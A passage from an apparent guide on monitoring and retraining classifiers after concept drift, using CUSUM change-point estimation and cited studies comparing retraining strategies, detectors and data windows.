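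A change can fail the check because it has already ended. Before dismissing an alarm, the owner should read some of the messages that caused it, since a fault that lasted an afternoon may come back.

The next task is to estimate when the change began, which can be well before the alarm. With CUSUM, the usual estimate is the first message after the score was last at zero. If the alarm comes at message 12,400 and the score was last at zero after message 11,950, the change probably began near message 11,951. For a rise from 10% to 15%, this estimate can easily be off by 200 messages, even with plenty of data from before and after the change. At 100 messages a day, that is two days, so the owner should look for causes over several days on either side of the estimated start.

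The date narrows the search for a cause to software releases, supplier announcements and staff changes around that time. Other signals, such as results on the fixed set of test messages, narrow it further. If the model and its software seem unchanged, the owner can compare inputs from before and after the date and have someone recheck a sample of the labels.

In *Handling Concept Drift for Predictions in Business Process Mining*, Baier, Reimold and Kühl (2020) describe a model that predicted how long orders would take to arrive at a large German company. Its accuracy fell sharply after about 35,000 orders. They later found that the share of purchasing steps handled automatically had jumped at about the same time. This figure wasn't available when the model made its predictions, so a monitor on the model's inputs couldn't have used it. They present the jump as a possible cause, because the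 matching dates don't prove that automation changed the delivery times.

### Whether to retrain, and on what

Retraining makes sense when the mail or the readers' wishes have changed permanently, but it can do harm when the alarm has another cause. If a new contractor mislabels messages, retraining would teach the filter the contractor's mistakes. If a software update cuts off long messages, the owner should repair the software instead. An owner who rents a model may not be able to retrain it, but may be able to return to an earlier version, adjust the prompt or change provider.

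Baier and colleagues tested how much retraining helps and which data to use for it. They had 70,774 purchase orders from 2016 to 2018 and trained a naive Bayes model on the first 2,000 to predict whether delivery would take up to 6 days, 7 to 39 days, or longer. Without updates, the model was right 54.0% of the time. Retraining after Page–Hinkley alarms raised this to 67.3%, and updating the model continuously without a detector raised it to 67.2%. Doing both gave 69.4%, so adding the detector to continuous updating improved accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

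They then compared three choices of training data for the version that used both: the last orders before the alarm, the first orders after it, and a mixture. The table gives the results with Page–Hinkley.

| Orders used for retraining | Last | Mixed | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 70.1% | 69.6% | 69.4% |
| 1,000 | 69.7% | 69.2% | 69.0% |
| 2,000 | 69.4% | 68.5% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 | 68.4% | 67.6% | 66.8% |

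The last orders before the alarm were always the best choice, and small batches worked better than large ones. Waiting for orders after the alarm means using the old model in the meantime, which does more harm as the batch grows. The last orders also work well if the alarm is late, because many of them then come from after the change. But if an alarm came only 50 orders after a sudden change, 450 of the last 500 orders would show the old behaviour.

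There are two reasons not to rely too much on these results. The simulation seems to have supplied delivery times immediately, but a third of the orders took about 40 days or longer to arrive, so an owner wouldn't know the delivery times of many recent orders when an alarm came. Baier and colleagues' Page–Hinkley threshold of 0.6 also looks extremely low, since Cerqueira and colleagues tried values from 30 to 2,000. If the detector received a 1 for each wrong prediction, a single error would add about 0.7 to its running total at this error rate, enough to set off an alarm. The simulation may therefore have retrained the model almost constantly, and the study didn't compare this with retraining at regular intervals.

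Old data is often worth keeping when retraining a model. Gower-Winter and colleagues retrained a random forest at regular intervals, either on all the data so far or on only the most recent batch. Using all the data gave better accuracy on 8 of 11 streams, including one where it reached 79.0% instead of 62.9%. The recent batch did better on the electricity data and both insect streams. Part of the advantage of using all the data probably comes from the size of the training set, since the recent batch held only 50 observations on most streams. An owner who has dated the change can train a model each way and compare the two on labelled messages from after the change that neither was trained on.

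Bifet and Gavaldà compared two ways of using the ADWIN detector in an experiment with naive Bayes. One rebuilt the whole model after each alarm, and the other adapted it continuously by giving every probability in the model its own ADWIN window. Rebuilding reached 70.7% accuracy and continuous adaptation reached 94.2%. Separate windows let the model update the probabilities that have changed and keep long, precise records of the others, while a rebuild discards them all. But continuous adaptation keeps changing a model whose behaviour someone has approved, so an alarm no longer distinguishes an unwanted change from the model's own learning.
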